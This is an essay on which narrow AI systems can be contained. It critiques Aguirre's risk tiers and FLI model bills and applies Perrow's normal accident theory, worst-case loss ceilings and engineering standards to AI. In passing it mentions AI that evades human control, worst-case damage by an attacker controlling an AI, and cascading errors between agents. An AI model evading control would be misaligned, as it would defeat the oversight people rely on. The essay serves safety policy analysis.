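# Which narrow AI systems can be contained: worst-case loss, coupling, reversibility and control authority by domain

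## Narrow AI, the proposed safe harbor and the question of where failures stop

Narrow AI means systems built for a fixed, limited set of tasks, however well they perform them. A program that plays Go is narrow, and so is a controller that only keeps the voltage on a power grid within bounds. Suppose both choose their actions without asking a person and outperform every human at their task. The same description then fits both, but a bad move by the Go program loses a game, while a bad command from the voltage controller can damage equipment or disconnect a line, and the people who lose power may live far from the substation where it happened.

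The description matters because some proposals for regulating AI rest on it. They would ban or tightly regulate AI that is autonomous, general and highly capable, and apply lighter rules to systems that lack one of those properties. Such a rule is simple to state and spares many harmless products. But regulators who relied on the description alone would treat the Go program and the voltage controller alike, and overlook what each one connects to, how fast its mistakes do damage and whether anyone can undo them.

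A detailed version of the idea comes from Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and executive director of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, biotechnology and nuclear weapons. Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* (March 2025) argues against building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do essentially all human cognitive work at expert level or above, and superintelligence, which would be more capable still. Aguirre wants "Tool AI" that stays under human control instead. The essay's home page, *We must not build AI to replace humans*, lists four measures: tracking the computation that AI systems use, capping it, strict legal liability for the most dangerous systems, and safety standards that rise with risk. The liability rules and safety standards are lighter for narrow systems.

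### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre interprets AGI as autonomy, generality and intelligence, and argues that the risk is most acute when a system has a high degree of all three. Keep The Future Human's *Appendixes* define each property and give examples of systems that do and do not meet that description.

A system has strong autonomy if it can carry out multi-step tasks, or take complex actions that matter in the real world, without much human oversight. It also counts if someone could easily modify it to do so. Self-driving vehicles, robots and financial trading bots qualify. Image classifiers and GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, do not.

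A system has strong generality if it has a wide scope of application, is competent at tasks it wasn't specifically trained for, and has a significant ability to learn new ones. GPT-4 has it, and so does MuZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned a range of board and video games. Self-driving vehicles, image generators and AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, do not.

A system has strong intelligence if it matches human experts on the tasks it does best or, if it is general, across a broad range of tasks. AlphaFold, MuZero and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 meet this standard, but GPT-4 and Siri do not.

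None of the definitions covers what happens when a system fails. The wording on real-world relevance comes closest, and on one reading it already separates the two systems above, since a move on a Go board changes nothing outside the game. Aguirre seems to read it that way. Keep The Future Human's *Chapter 9* places AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, among the least problematic kinds of AI, as "capable but narrow and very controllable". But this reading still groups together all systems that act in the world. A warehouse robot that moves boxes and a controller that adjusts grid voltages are both strongly autonomous.

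Aguirre trusts narrow systems because people can predict their scope. A top chess program may play moves that no human would foresee, but it will go on playing chess. This seems right, and predictable scope is a safety property because it makes a voltage controller, for example, unlikely to commit fraud or hack computers. But people can know the controller's scope without knowing how much damage voltage commands can do by themselves.

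### Strict liability and the harbors

The legal publication Lawfare explains that under the ordinary negligence standard, a developer pays for harm only if it failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, it may have to pay even if it took all due care. Courts reserve strict liability for a few categories, including "abnormally dangerous" activities. Keep The Future Human's *Chapter 8* gives the transport of explosives, gasoline and poisons as precedents. Aguirre would add to these the creation and operation of AI that is highly general, capable and autonomous. Liability would also be joint and several, so every responsible party would be liable and they would divide the shares among themselves. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or willful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases.

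A safe harbor is a rule that spares a class of systems from stricter liability or regulation if they meet stated conditions. Aguirre's appendix on liability offers five, and any one of them returns the developer to ordinary fault-based liability:

- The system used little computation, at least ten times less than the proposed caps.
- It is "weak", meaning roughly below human expert level at its intended tasks.
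- It is "narrow", with a fixed and quite limited scope that its developers specifically designed and trained it for.
- It is "passive", which means that even after modest modification it can do very little without direct human involvement and control.
- Its developer can guarantee that it is safe, secure and controllable.

So the safe harbor does not give narrow systems immunity. Aguirre gives the example of a self-driving car, which is narrow and autonomous, so it would escape the enhanced liability but remain under the considerable regulation that already governs it. To qualify for the harbor, a developer has to submit a safety case, a reasoned argument with evidence that the system is safe enough, and an agency or an accredited auditor has to approve it.

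The computation harbor is easier to qualify for, because a developer only has to supply credible estimates of how much computing the system takes. I expect many narrow systems would use this harbor.

By Aguirre's figures, training took about 2×10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) for GPT-4 and about 2×10²⁰, a hundred-thousandth as many, for AlphaFold. The safe harbor's limit could be as high as 10²⁶ FLOP. A voltage controller trained with as much compute as AlphaFold would fall far below that limit, and it would qualify for ordinary liability without anyone having to examine the grid.

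### The risk tiers

Regulators would assign each system a risk tier (RT) based on how many of the three properties it has to a strong degree. A separate top tier would apply based on the amount of computation alone.

| Tier | Trigger | Before training | Before deployment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RT-0 | No strong property | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | One strong property | Nothing | Depends on risk and use; possibly a safety case for national authorities to approve |
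| RT-2 | Two strong properties | Registration with a national authority | Approved safety case that holds the risk of major harm under an authorized level; independent audits |
| RT-3 | All three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case guaranteeing bounded risk; further specifications, including an off switch that nobody can remove |
| RT-4 | Over 10²⁷ FLOP in training or 10²⁰ FLOP per second in operation | Ban until an international agreement lifts the cap | The same ban |

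The tiers do take consequences into account. At RT-1 the deployment rules are "based on risk and use", which would let an authority approve a Go program easily and question a medical device. At RT-2 the developer has to put a bound on major harm, whatever the system is for. In a footnote to the eighth chapter, Aguirre writes that an expert virology system, even a narrow and passive one, "should probably go in a higher tier". Counting only strong properties would put it in RT-1, since intelligence is the only one it has. Aguirre also warns that a tool need not be safe, and compares a chainsaw with a pet tiger.

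The scheme lacks a way to judge those consequences. The count determines the tier, and possible damage is considered afterwards, through a case-by-case decision or an exception like the one for virology. Aguirre does not specify which uses are risky enough to need a safety case at RT-1 or how much harm counts as "major".

A superhuman trading bot shows how the count works:

1. *Autonomy.* Strong, because Aguirre's appendix names financial trading bots as an example.
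2. *Generality.* Weak, if the bot does nothing but trade. The appendix treats self-driving vehicles the same way.
3. *Intelligence.* Strong, because the bot outperforms human experts at the task it does best.
4. *Computation.* Presumably far below the RT-4 limits.

Two strong properties put the bot in RT-2. Its developer would have to register it before training and pass a safety case and audits before deployment. The bot counts as narrow for liability purposes, so the developer could claim the safe harbor and face only the fault-based standard.

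A trading bot gets the same tier whether it manages one person's savings or commits a large bank's capital across several linked markets, although an auditor reviewing the safety case would surely notice the difference. If the bot's trading falls below expert level, it drops to RT-1, where a safety case is only a possibility, and it gains a claim to the harbor for weak systems. That may be sensible for a chatbot, since a less capable one can do less, but incompetence is one of the main ways a system that controls money or machinery can cause a loss.

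### Revisions since March 2025

Aguirre's tiers revised an earlier set in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools*, published on 6 February 2025. The earlier set required national authorities to audit every RT-1 system. At RT-3, it also required formal verification, a mathematical proof that the system meets its specifications. Aguirre's version replaced the proof with a safety case and made the RT-1 rules depend on risk and use, so AlphaFold, which the institute had placed in RT-1, would no longer automatically require an audit.

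Aguirre's *Chapter 8* (2025) has not changed since 11 March 2025, according to its website, and Aguirre's later essay, *Control Inversion*, keeps the same three properties. In a passage quoted by Clark (2025) in *Import AI 435*, Aguirre argues that as AI becomes more intelligent, general and especially autonomous, it will absorb power instead of granting it.

In July 2026, FLI published two model bills for US states, both by Alex Tsalidis. *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, 2026) ties strict liability to the size of the harm: at least 100 deaths, substantial injury or illness for at least 500 people, more than $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Autonomy is no longer a condition, but the bill still covers only models that can work across two or more domains of human cognition, from developers that have trained with more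 than about 10²⁶ FLOP. It expressly excludes models for "a single, well-defined task within a constrained operational environment".

The bill would therefore not cover a voltage controller that blacked out a state, even though that harm is on its list. The controller would fail the two-domain test even if a lawyer argued that a live power grid is not a constrained environment, a term the bill leaves undefined. Victims could still sue for negligence or under other existing law, which the bill preserves.

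The companion bill, *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (Tsalidis, 2026), comes closer to addressing the features that separate the controller from the Go program. It would have courts consider whether operators could intervene "in time relative to the speed and reversibility of model action". An override that nobody could use under realistic conditions would not be enough to clear the developer. These are good questions to ask about a grid controller, but the bill makes the same exception for single-task systems, so courts would ask them only about general models.

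On 4 December 2026, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) also proposed the *AI Threat Prevention Act*, which would require independent safety testing before AI systems are used or deployed and ban the most dangerous ones outright. The Act's summary cites cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and AI that evades human control. At least the weapons concern could apply to a narrow system, as Aguirre's virology footnote already recognized.

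### What decides where a failure stops

An actuator is a device that turns a signal into a change in the world, such as a motor, a valve or a circuit breaker. Software can do the same without moving parts, as when an order reaches a stock exchange and changes who owns what. The voltage controller has many actuators, whereas a Go program on a laptop has only the picture of a board on its screen.

A failure is local when its damage stays with the equipment, site or people the system was dealing with directly, and sets off no further failures elsewhere. A local failure can still be fatal, as when a self-driving car hits and kills a pedestrian. If a wrong voltage setting trips one power line, overloads the next and blacks out a city, the failure is not local, even if nobody is hurt.

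The consequence ceiling is the largest loss a system could cause, through the actions open to it, before someone outside can stop it. Because it measures the worst case, a low error rate does not reduce it. For the trading bot, it includes all the money the bot could commit before someone cut it off, plus the losses its trades could cause others. The ceiling is often hard to estimate, but the concept applies to any system, narrow or general.

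Eight features of a system and its surroundings bear on how high that ceiling is and whether a failure stays local:

- **Largest possible loss:** some domains, such as board games, offer no route to serious damage however badly the system performs.
- **Coupling:** where parts have little slack between them, a fault in one quickly forces changes in others, which the sociologist Charles Perrow combined with unforeseen interactions in a theory of accidents.
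- **Control authority:** a system that only advises has less reach than one whose outputs move machinery or money without a person's consent.
- **Time to harm:** people can stop an error only if they can detect it, diagnose it and act before the damage becomes unavoidable.
- **Reversibility:** some actions can be undone fully and cheaply, some only in part, and some never.
- **Replication:** a flaw in one system becomes a much larger problem when thousands of identical copies share it and can fail together.
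- **Accumulation:** harms too small to notice in any single case can add up to a large one over millions of people.
- **Superhuman skill:** a system far better than people at its one task may find outcomes within that task that its designers never considered.

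## Perrow's theory of interactive complexity and tight coupling

The sociologist Charles Perrow's theory grew out of a paper he prepared for the presidential commission on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. It tries to explain why some small faults wreck a plant while others stop at one component. Perrow argued that systems that combine interactive complexity and tight coupling will eventually have a serious accident, however well people design and run them. Interactive complexity is the degree to which parts can affect one another in ways that designers and operators did not foresee or cannot see. Tight coupling is the absence of slack, delay or substitutes between parts.

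Perrow called an accident that arises this way a system accident, or a "normal" accident, because the potential for it is part of the system, even if it happens very rarely. He based the theory on accidents involving ordinary machinery, not AI.

### Four failures at Three Mile Island

Perrow, in *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia article that restates the theory, puts the accident down to four failures. Three of them had happened before, the fourth was in a newly installed safety device, and operators could easily have handled any one of them alone. The details come from Perrow's *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981):

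1. A faulty check valve let water into the condensate polisher, which purifies water on its way back to the steam generators. This probably started the accident, by interrupting the flow of water that carries heat away from the reactor.
2. The backup supply of that water could not get through, because workers had closed two valves for a routine test and had not reopened them.
3. A relief valve opened to let off pressure, as it should, and then stuck open, so the reactor began to lose coolant.
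4. A control-room indicator made the relief valve look closed. The plant had added the indicator after the same valve failed once before, but it showed only whether a signal had gone to the valve, not whether the valve had moved.

An emergency system began forcing water into the reactor. The operators saw pressure fall in the core and rise in the pressurizer, the tank that keeps the coolant under pressure. They had no gauge for the water level in the core. They had learned in training to fear a completely full pressurizer, which can damage the plant, so they cut the emergency water to about half. The relief valve was open, so this made the loss of coolant worse. More than half of the core melted. Perrow thinks all of it might have melted if someone who arrived about two hours into the accident had not worked out what was wrong.

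A similar valve had stuck open in September 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there also cut the emergency water. But that reactor was running at about nine percent of capacity, and the operators found and bypassed the valve before the core was damaged. Three Mile Island had much less slack. Its steam generators could boil dry in two or three minutes, compared with 15 or 30 in rival designs.

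After the accident, the reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, told plants with this equipment to keep the emergency water on. A few months later those instructions proved dangerous at another plant, and the rules moved back toward the old ones. This may be better evidence for Perrow's theory than the accident itself, because experts who had just studied one failure in detail still could not write a rule that was safe in the next one.

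### The checklist and the chart

Perrow lists eight signs of interactive complexity. Each has an opposite that marks a "linear" system, in which parts affect each other in a visible and expected order.

| Complex | Linear |
| --- | --- |
| Parts close together | Parts spread apart |
| Common-mode connections, where one part serves several others | Dedicated connections |
| Interconnected subsystems | Segregated subsystems |
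| Limited substitutions | Easy substitutions |
| Feedback loops | Few feedback loops |
| Multiple controls that interact | Single-purpose, segregated controls |
| Indirect information | Direct information |
| Limited understanding | Extensive understanding |

Six more pairs separate tight coupling from loose.

| Tight | Loose |
| --- | --- |
| Processing cannot wait | Delays are possible |
| Fixed sequence of steps | Order can change |
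| Only one way to reach the goal | Alternative methods |
| Little slack in supplies, equipment or staff | Slack is possible |
| Only the buffers and backups that designers built in | Others turn up by luck |
| Only the substitutes that designers planned for | Others turn up by luck |

The misleading valve indicator at Three Mile Island is a case of indirect information, and a steam generator that boils dry in two minutes is a process that cannot wait. Perrow uses the two properties as the axes of a chart and places real systems on it. Some of them are:

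| | Linear | Complex |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Tight** | Dams, power grids, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, space missions |
| **Loose** | Assembly lines, most manufacturing, the post office | Universities, research firms |

An assembly line is linear because a failure in the middle will not interact unexpectedly with one near the end. A chemical plant may use waste heat from one stage to warm another, so faults in distant parts of the plant can interact. A university is full of unexpected interactions, but it can find another teacher, reorder its courses or reverse a bad decision.

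Perrow says that most systems become more linear or more loosely coupled over time. His examples are the jet engine, which is simpler than the piston engine, and air traffic control, which gained slack once rules on spacing and narrow routes kept aircraft apart.

Perrow counts banking and financial systems among the complex and tightly coupled ones, so the trading bot from the previous section would fall in the worst cell of his chart. The voltage controller would fall one cell to the left, beside dams. That cell isn't safe either, because when part of a dam fails, the cause is easy to understand but nobody can isolate the failure, and it brings down other parts. Coupling therefore seems to matter more than complexity in determining where failures stop, since tight coupling lets a fault spread, while complexity makes it harder for people to foresee the fault or recognize it in time.

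It also matters where one system ends and the next begins. At the start of 2000, date errors remaining in some computers caused failures in cash machines, credit card systems and power plants around the world, but the failures stayed isolated. Perrow attributes much of this to earlier repairs, but also concludes that the world is less tightly coupled than many had thought. On this view, the theory fits a single hard-wired system, such as one plant or one aircraft, which may be only loosely linked to others. A regulator could then accept tight coupling inside a warehouse if the warehouse has little connection to other systems.

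### Catastrophic potential and the problem of control

Perrow adds a third condition, catastrophic potential, because a toy factory could be complex and tightly coupled without worrying anyone outside it. His definition in *Normal Accidents*, as quoted in *Book Review*, a review on an Ohio University site, covers enterprises that can kill hundreds of people in one blow, or shorten or cripple the lives of thousands or millions more. The reviewer points out that this excludes the everyday harm from burning fossil fuels, which is diffuse and happens by design. It would exclude many harms from recommender systems for the same reason.

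Perrow offers three policies for systems that meet all three conditions: abandoning them, scaling them back sharply to reduce the possible damage, or redesigning them completely to be more linear and more loosely coupled. Some redesigns look easy. For example, Perrow sees no engineering need to keep pools of spent fuel on top of nuclear plants, where a power failure could set them off. The three policies differ most from Aguirre's tiers in that none of them depends on how capable the controller is.

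Better management is not on the list, because Perrow thinks the two features call for opposite kinds of management:

- Tight coupling calls for central control. Events move quickly and in a fixed order, and only people at the top can see the state of the whole system.
- Complexity calls for local control. Only the operators nearest the equipment can make sense of an unexpected interaction between small failures.

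An organization can't easily centralize and decentralize control at the same time, and Perrow found that risky systems usually erred toward centralization. Automation may help with tight coupling, since a voltage controller can supply the instant, coordinated response it requires. But if something goes wrong that the designers never imagined, a person nearby still has to notice it and have the authority to override the machine.

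### Organizations that rarely fail

Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and others studied organizations that run dangerous technology and avoid accidents, partly in reaction to Perrow. According to the summary of their work in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018), these "high reliability organizations" study every known failure and near miss, and they practice improvising. Dietterich argues that people and AI together must work this way wherever an error could be catastrophic.

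The researchers also had an answer to the problem of control. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) describes how these organizations leave decisions to the people on the spot but centralize goals and culture, so that everyone makes local choices with the same priorities.

Dulac, Marais and Leveson reply that the high-reliability researchers picked the wrong systems to test Perrow's theory (*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, 2011). Those researchers had studied two aircraft carriers, US air traffic control, utility grid management and firefighting teams. Air traffic control is safe, on this account, because its designers deliberately decoupled it. They divided the sky into sectors, restricted how controllers hand aircraft over and left enough space between planes to correct a mistake. Carriers in peacetime can delay or divert a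 landing. The high-reliability researchers themselves wrote that people in these organizations know almost everything technical about their work, which is close to the opposite of interactive complexity. The organizations' good safety records therefore fit Perrow's theory quite well.

The grid managers are a harder case because Perrow's own chart classes power grids as tightly coupled. But it also classes them as linear, so a well-run grid doesn't refute his claim that accidents are inevitable in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. It does suggest that skilled people can keep a tightly coupled system running for a long time if they understand it.

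Scott Sagan compared how well the two theories explained accidents and near misses in the US nuclear weapons system, and found that Perrow's explained them better. Shrivastava and colleagues later tried to reconcile the theories by looking at how organizations change over time. As Williams and Yampolskiy summarize it, an organization can be highly reliable for years while daily practice slowly drifts away from written procedure, until an emergency demands close coordination that its staff can no longer manage. Shrivastava and colleagues also object that it hardly matters whether an accident is inevitable if the expected wait for one is longer than the life of the system. Regulators should take this objection seriously because they need to know how often accidents will happen, and Perrow's chart gives no rates.

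### Designing hazards out

Dulac and colleagues agree with Perrow that complexity and coupling raise risk, but they criticize him for considering redundancy (backups and extra safety devices) as the only engineering remedy. They accept that redundancy can backfire. At the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

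But designers have other tools, many of which make a system simpler. They can replace a hazardous material with a harmless one, decouple parts, or add interlocks, which physically prevent dangerous combinations of actions. They can also limit the damage from accidents they didn't foresee, for example by equipping a ship with lifeboats, which are needed whatever makes it sink.

This objection is fair to the 1981 article, in which Perrow writes that normal accidents "cannot be prevented". It's less fair to the encyclopedia article, where decoupling and simplification are among the recommended policies. The remaining disagreement is about whether owners will accept some loss of efficiency. Dulac and colleagues expect simpler designs to achieve the same basic goals with that loss, whereas Perrow expects owners to resist it.

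Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, challenge the idea that such accidents are unforeseeable. They argue that people usually knew about the hazards behind famous disasters but failed to act for organizational, political or economic reasons. Perrow agrees with much of this, and classes the *Challenger*, Chernobyl and Bhopal disasters as avoidable mistakes rather than system accidents.

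Engineers foresaw even the Three Mile Island accident. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority described the mechanism in a memo that reached the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in November 1977. After the incident at Davis-Besse, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox wrote a memo warning against cutting the emergency water, which was still circulating within the company 19 months later, when the accident happened.

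Perrow answers that such warnings stand out only in hindsight, since utilities were sending the commission about 2,000 reports of safety events a year. Loose coupling between companies also made the warnings less likely to get through, so the slack that keeps a failure from spreading can slow news of it. The number of reports explains why people missed the memos, but the accident was still foreseeable, because someone had foreseen it. A better system for sorting warnings might have helped.

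### Measuring and testing the theory

Perrow gives no units for interactive complexity or coupling. Hopkins, cited in Sammarco's *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems* (2005), argues that the concepts are ill-defined and lack criteria for measurement. The two are also not clearly independent. Dulac and colleagues think tight coupling itself creates complexity, and Perrow's 1981 article uses "highly interactive" and "tightly coupled" as near synonyms. Williams and Yampolskiy add that complexity depends partly on the observer, because a process that baffles a new operator may look simple to an experienced one.

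Sammarco tried to measure complexity by drawing a system's requirements as a graph, with a node for each variable and a link wherever one variable depends on another. One measure was cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through the graph. It equals the number of links minus the number of nodes, plus two. Four nodes in a chain have three links and therefore one path. Adding four more links raises the number of paths to five, so the system can behave in more ways that an operator doesn't expect.

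In the experiment, 32 people operated simpler and more complex versions of a simulated lighting system and rated how predictable, observable and usable each was. They rated the more complex versions lower on all three, and five of 15 candidate measures correlated with the ratings. This shows that some of what Perrow calls complexity can be counted. But the study measured perceptions, not accidents, and it counted only features of complexity, so it provides no measure of coupling.

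Frederick Wolf tested the theory against accident records. According to *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001), very few such tests had appeared since Perrow's book in 1984. To estimate how many different states a refinery could be in, Wolf built a complexity index from the number of processing units, the pipes between them and the points where they connect. Sammarco reports that refineries with high complexity and tight coupling had more accidental releases of hazardous material, and more fires and explosions.

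*Normal accident theory validated* (Wolf, 2002) used data on 70 US refineries from 1993 to 1997 and found a significant relationship (p = 0.01) between a refinery's available resources and how often it accidentally released hazardous substances. Wolf treats scarce resources as a source of tight coupling, so a plant's budget, as well as its chemistry, can make it tightly coupled. A related analysis, *Resource Availability, Commitment and Environmental Reliability & Safety*, also covered 70 refineries over the same period. It found that resources still predicted releases after controlling for complexity and coupling, but capital spending on health, environment and safety did not.

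That last result would fit Perrow's theory, since general slack seemed to help where specific safety spending did not. But it might also mean that the refineries with the worst problems spent the most on fixing them. The p-value doesn't measure the size of the effect, and most releases are far smaller than the catastrophes the theory is about. The refinery data support a modest version of Perrow's claim, that complexity and tight coupling raise the rate of accidents within one industry, but they can't show that accidents are inevitable or that the chart ranks a refinery correctly against a dam.

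The claim that normal accidents are inevitable may be untestable. *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* points out that no accident-free record, however long, can rule out a normal accident in the future. In 1981 Perrow did predict about 16 more serious accidents or near accidents at nuclear plants within five years, but "near accident" is vague enough that the count could vary widely.

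### Opacity in AI systems

*Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'* (Maas, 2018) argues that even narrow AI is prone to normal accidents, possibly more so than nuclear power or aviation. Many AI models are opaque, so nobody can fully trace how they reach an output or test them on every situation they will meet. Operators may then not know what a near miss looks like, and so lose the early warnings that other industries learn from. Safety features can add to the opacity, because each monitor or automatic cutoff is another part that can fail unnoticed.

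Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, give machine translation as an example. Older programs worked in separate steps, and engineers could check the result of each step before the next one began. A modern system does everything in one neural network, with no intermediate checkpoint where someone could catch an early mistake.

Both arguments move rather quickly from opaque models to complex systems. Perrow's interactive complexity concerns how the parts of a system affect one another. A Go program's neural network may be impossible to interpret, but on a laptop it has nothing to interact with. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that applying Perrow to a particular AI deployment requires an account of the relevant interactions. In Perrow's theory, opacity becomes dangerous when the model is part of a larger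 system and people have to work out during an emergency whether the model has failed.

A predictable task doesn't rule this out. Williams and Yampolskiy describe "bursting" in adaptive controllers of the 1970s and 1980s, which were not AI but adjusted their own settings as they ran. During a long calm period, the incoming data varied too little for the controller to estimate its settings correctly, so the settings drifted until the controller suddenly began to oscillate. The oscillation gave it better data, and it became stable again. No part had broken, and the fault appeared only when the controller was running a real plant. A voltage controller that keeps learning on a quiet grid might have the same problem.

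Conversely, an unreliable model can be part of a safe system. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) applies Leveson's point to AI weather forecasts in aviation. The forecasts can be wrong without endangering anyone if the rest of the system keeps a bad forecast from becoming a hazard.

### Speed and linked systems

Maas's second concern is that AI can make and carry out decisions faster than the older systems Perrow studied, so a person watching may not have time to stop an error. Bianchi and colleagues add that, at a constant error rate, a faster system makes more errors in the same time. If one decision in a hundred is wrong, a clerk who makes 100 decisions a day makes one error, and a program that makes 100,000 makes 1,000.

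Speed matters less if a slow step follows the system's output. Maas makes an exception for algorithms that inform prison sentences, because courts act on the output slowly enough for people to spot errors, at least in principle. Bianchi and colleagues suggest adding such a delay on purpose. If a language model helps to control a car, requiring the driver to confirm each operation on a screen would loosen the coupling. But a delay would make a system less useful if its value lies in its speed, as with the trading bot.

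In early 2023, Bianchi and colleagues put current AI in the complex but loosely coupled cell, because few systems connected one model to another. They expected it to move toward the complex and tightly coupled cell, which holds nuclear plants. AI has since moved part of the way. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes "cascading reliability failures", in which one AI agent makes an error and the next accepts it as valid input. The risk is higher when agents pass work along in ordinary language, which offers more ways to express a mistake than a structured format does. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats such failures as a problem that no developer or operator can solve alone.

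This work is mostly about general-purpose agents. Narrow systems have an advantage, since a voltage controller that can send only a number within a fixed range gives the next machine fewer kinds of error to pass on. A wrong number can still do damage if the next machine acts on it at once.

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) uses "strong coupling" for agents that are too close and too similar, so that bad behavior spreads faster among them. Similarity is a different problem from lack of slack, because two identical controllers with no connection between them can fail on the same day from a shared flaw, and adding slack would not help.

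### Scoring a robot vacuum cleaner

Williams and Yampolskiy turn Perrow's chart into a scoring method. They rate the coupling and complexity around an AI component to estimate the risk of a system accident, from low to catastrophic. They separately score opacity, speed, how often people check the system, and how easily they can correct it, because all four affect whether anyone could step in. The method also includes an estimate of the most damage an attacker could do with whatever the AI controls, which is similar to the consequence ceiling.

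That last figure depends heavily on which backups the analyst assumes will work. Williams and Yampolskiy show that if a component that cools a nuclear plant fails, the result could be a lost day of production, the loss of the core, or harm to millions of people if the containment also fails.

Williams and Yampolskiy use the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, as their example of a harmless system. It moves within seconds of each decision, and its owner may not check on it for weeks. They rate its movement through a home as a medium risk for a system accident because small changes in a room can alter its path in ways the owner doesn't understand. But an attacker with full control could do only about $200 of damage, by knocking over furniture or driving the robot down the stairs. A footnote adds that, after they wrote this, a similar robot got tangled in the hair of someone sleeping on the floor,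 and paramedics had to free the person. Williams and Yampolskiy acknowledge that this was more harm than they had thought such a robot could do.

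## The largest loss a domain allows, from board games to warehouses

Williams and Yampolskiy estimated the Roomba's consequence ceiling at $200. They considered the furniture and the stairs, but not a person asleep on the floor. A precise definition of the ceiling makes such omissions easier to find.

A policy is a rule that picks an action for every situation. Let Π be the set of all policies that a system's actuators permit, and T the moment when someone outside stops the system. Let L(π, T) be the loss from following policy π until T, in the worst circumstances that could plausibly hold, including any damage already under way that nobody can halt. The ceiling is then:

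C = the maximum of L(π, T) over every π in Π

The maximum covers policies the developers never intended and the system would almost certainly never follow. If a voltage controller can choose any setting between two limits once a second, its policies include jumping from one limit to the other every second. T depends on how fast people can react, which is a separate problem in fast domains such as trading.

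The ceiling differs from the expected loss, which weights each outcome by its probability, and from the worst loss so far. Suppose a bank runs two trading bots. The first can commit only £100, and loses it on one day in ten. The second can commit £10 million, and has a one-in-a-million chance each day of losing it all. Leaving aside losses to other traders, the expected loss is £10 a day for both, but the ceilings are £100 and £10 million. The second bot has a 99.6 percent chance of losing nothing over ten years, so a bank that compared the worst losses so far would probably judge it safer.

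The largest possible loss depends mostly on how much energy or value the system can reach. For a robot, this includes the battery and whatever would burn if the battery caught fire. The number of people nearby matters too, since the same fire does less harm in an empty field than beside a housing estate. Barriers can reduce the possible loss, whether they are physical, like a fire wall, or legal, like a trading limit. A legal barrier does this only if someone enforces it before the loss happens.

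An engineer can estimate much of the largest possible loss even when no one understands how an AI model chooses its actions, because people can still measure a battery or count the houses on a street.

### How engineers rank systems by their worst consequence

Trevor Kletz, a chemical engineer at the British company ICI, argued from the late 1970s that the best way to make a plant safe is to keep less hazardous material in it. His slogan was "what you don't have, can't leak". His approach, inherently safer design, also involves using safer substances, milder temperatures and pressures, and simpler plants.

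The standard example is Bhopal in India, where methyl isocyanate escaped from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in December 1984 and killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people, by Perrow's figures. The plant made this chemical only as a step toward its final product but kept tonnes of it in tanks, which Kletz pointed out was convenient but not essential. Dulac and colleagues similarly rank removing the hazard among the most effective ways to make a system safe, and backups and protection systems among the least effective and most expensive.

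The European Union's Seveso directive, which it named after a 1976 chemical accident in Italy, turns quantity into a legal test:

1. The operator of a site lists each dangerous substance and the largest amount likely to be there at any one time. Average stock doesn't count.
2. The operator looks up two thresholds for each substance. For chlorine they are 10 and 25 tonnes, and for pure ammonia 50 and 200 tonnes.
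3. For substances with the same kind of hazard, the operator divides each amount by its threshold and adds up the fractions. Six tonnes of chlorine and 30 tonnes of ammonia come to 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 on the lower thresholds, and 0.24 + 0.15 = 0.39 on the upper ones.
4. A total of 1 or more puts the site in that tier, so this one is in the lower tier. Its operator must notify the authorities and adopt a written policy for preventing major accidents. In the upper tier, the operator must also submit a full safety report and draw up an emergency plan, and the authorities must plan for an accident that reaches beyond the fence.

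For methyl isocyanate, the upper tier starts at 150 kilograms.

Aviation has the closest precedent for software. Under DO-178C, the standard American and European regulators accept for aircraft software, engineers work out the worst failure a program could cause or contribute to. The severity of that failure determines the program's level, which sets how many objectives its developers have to meet when they write and test it.

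| Level | Worst failure | Objectives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Catastrophic: loss of the aircraft, usually with many deaths | 71 |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people, or a large loss of safety margin | 69 |
| C | Major: a significant loss of safety margin, possibly with injuries | 62 |
| D | Minor: a slight loss of safety margin or some extra work for the crew | 26 |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 |

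A chess game on a passenger's screen would normally be Level E, and software that moves the control surfaces would be Level A, even if the chess program is more intelligent. One might want to separate the Go program from the voltage controller in a similar way. Aguirre's tiers instead start from a count of the system's properties.

Insurers of large buildings estimate a maximum foreseeable loss, which is the damage from a fire when the sprinklers fail and the fire service comes late, so the fire spreads until it reaches a fire wall or open ground, or has nothing left to burn. Assuming that safety equipment fails is also useful when estimating a consequence ceiling, because a smaller tank lowers the ceiling whatever goes wrong, while a sprinkler lowers it only if it works. Similarly, the T in the definition has to be the moment when someone actually stops the damage, which may be long after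 help arrives.

### Go and chess

A Go program can choose one of the board's 361 points or pass. On a laptop, its choice changes only the display, so a bad move can cause harm only through a person who sees it. A player might lose a prize or a bet, but no more than the stake, and a student might learn a bad opening. The same limits apply to a chess program. Either program could have a security flaw that lets an attacker into the laptop, but so could any software, and the flaw would be unrelated to the moves.

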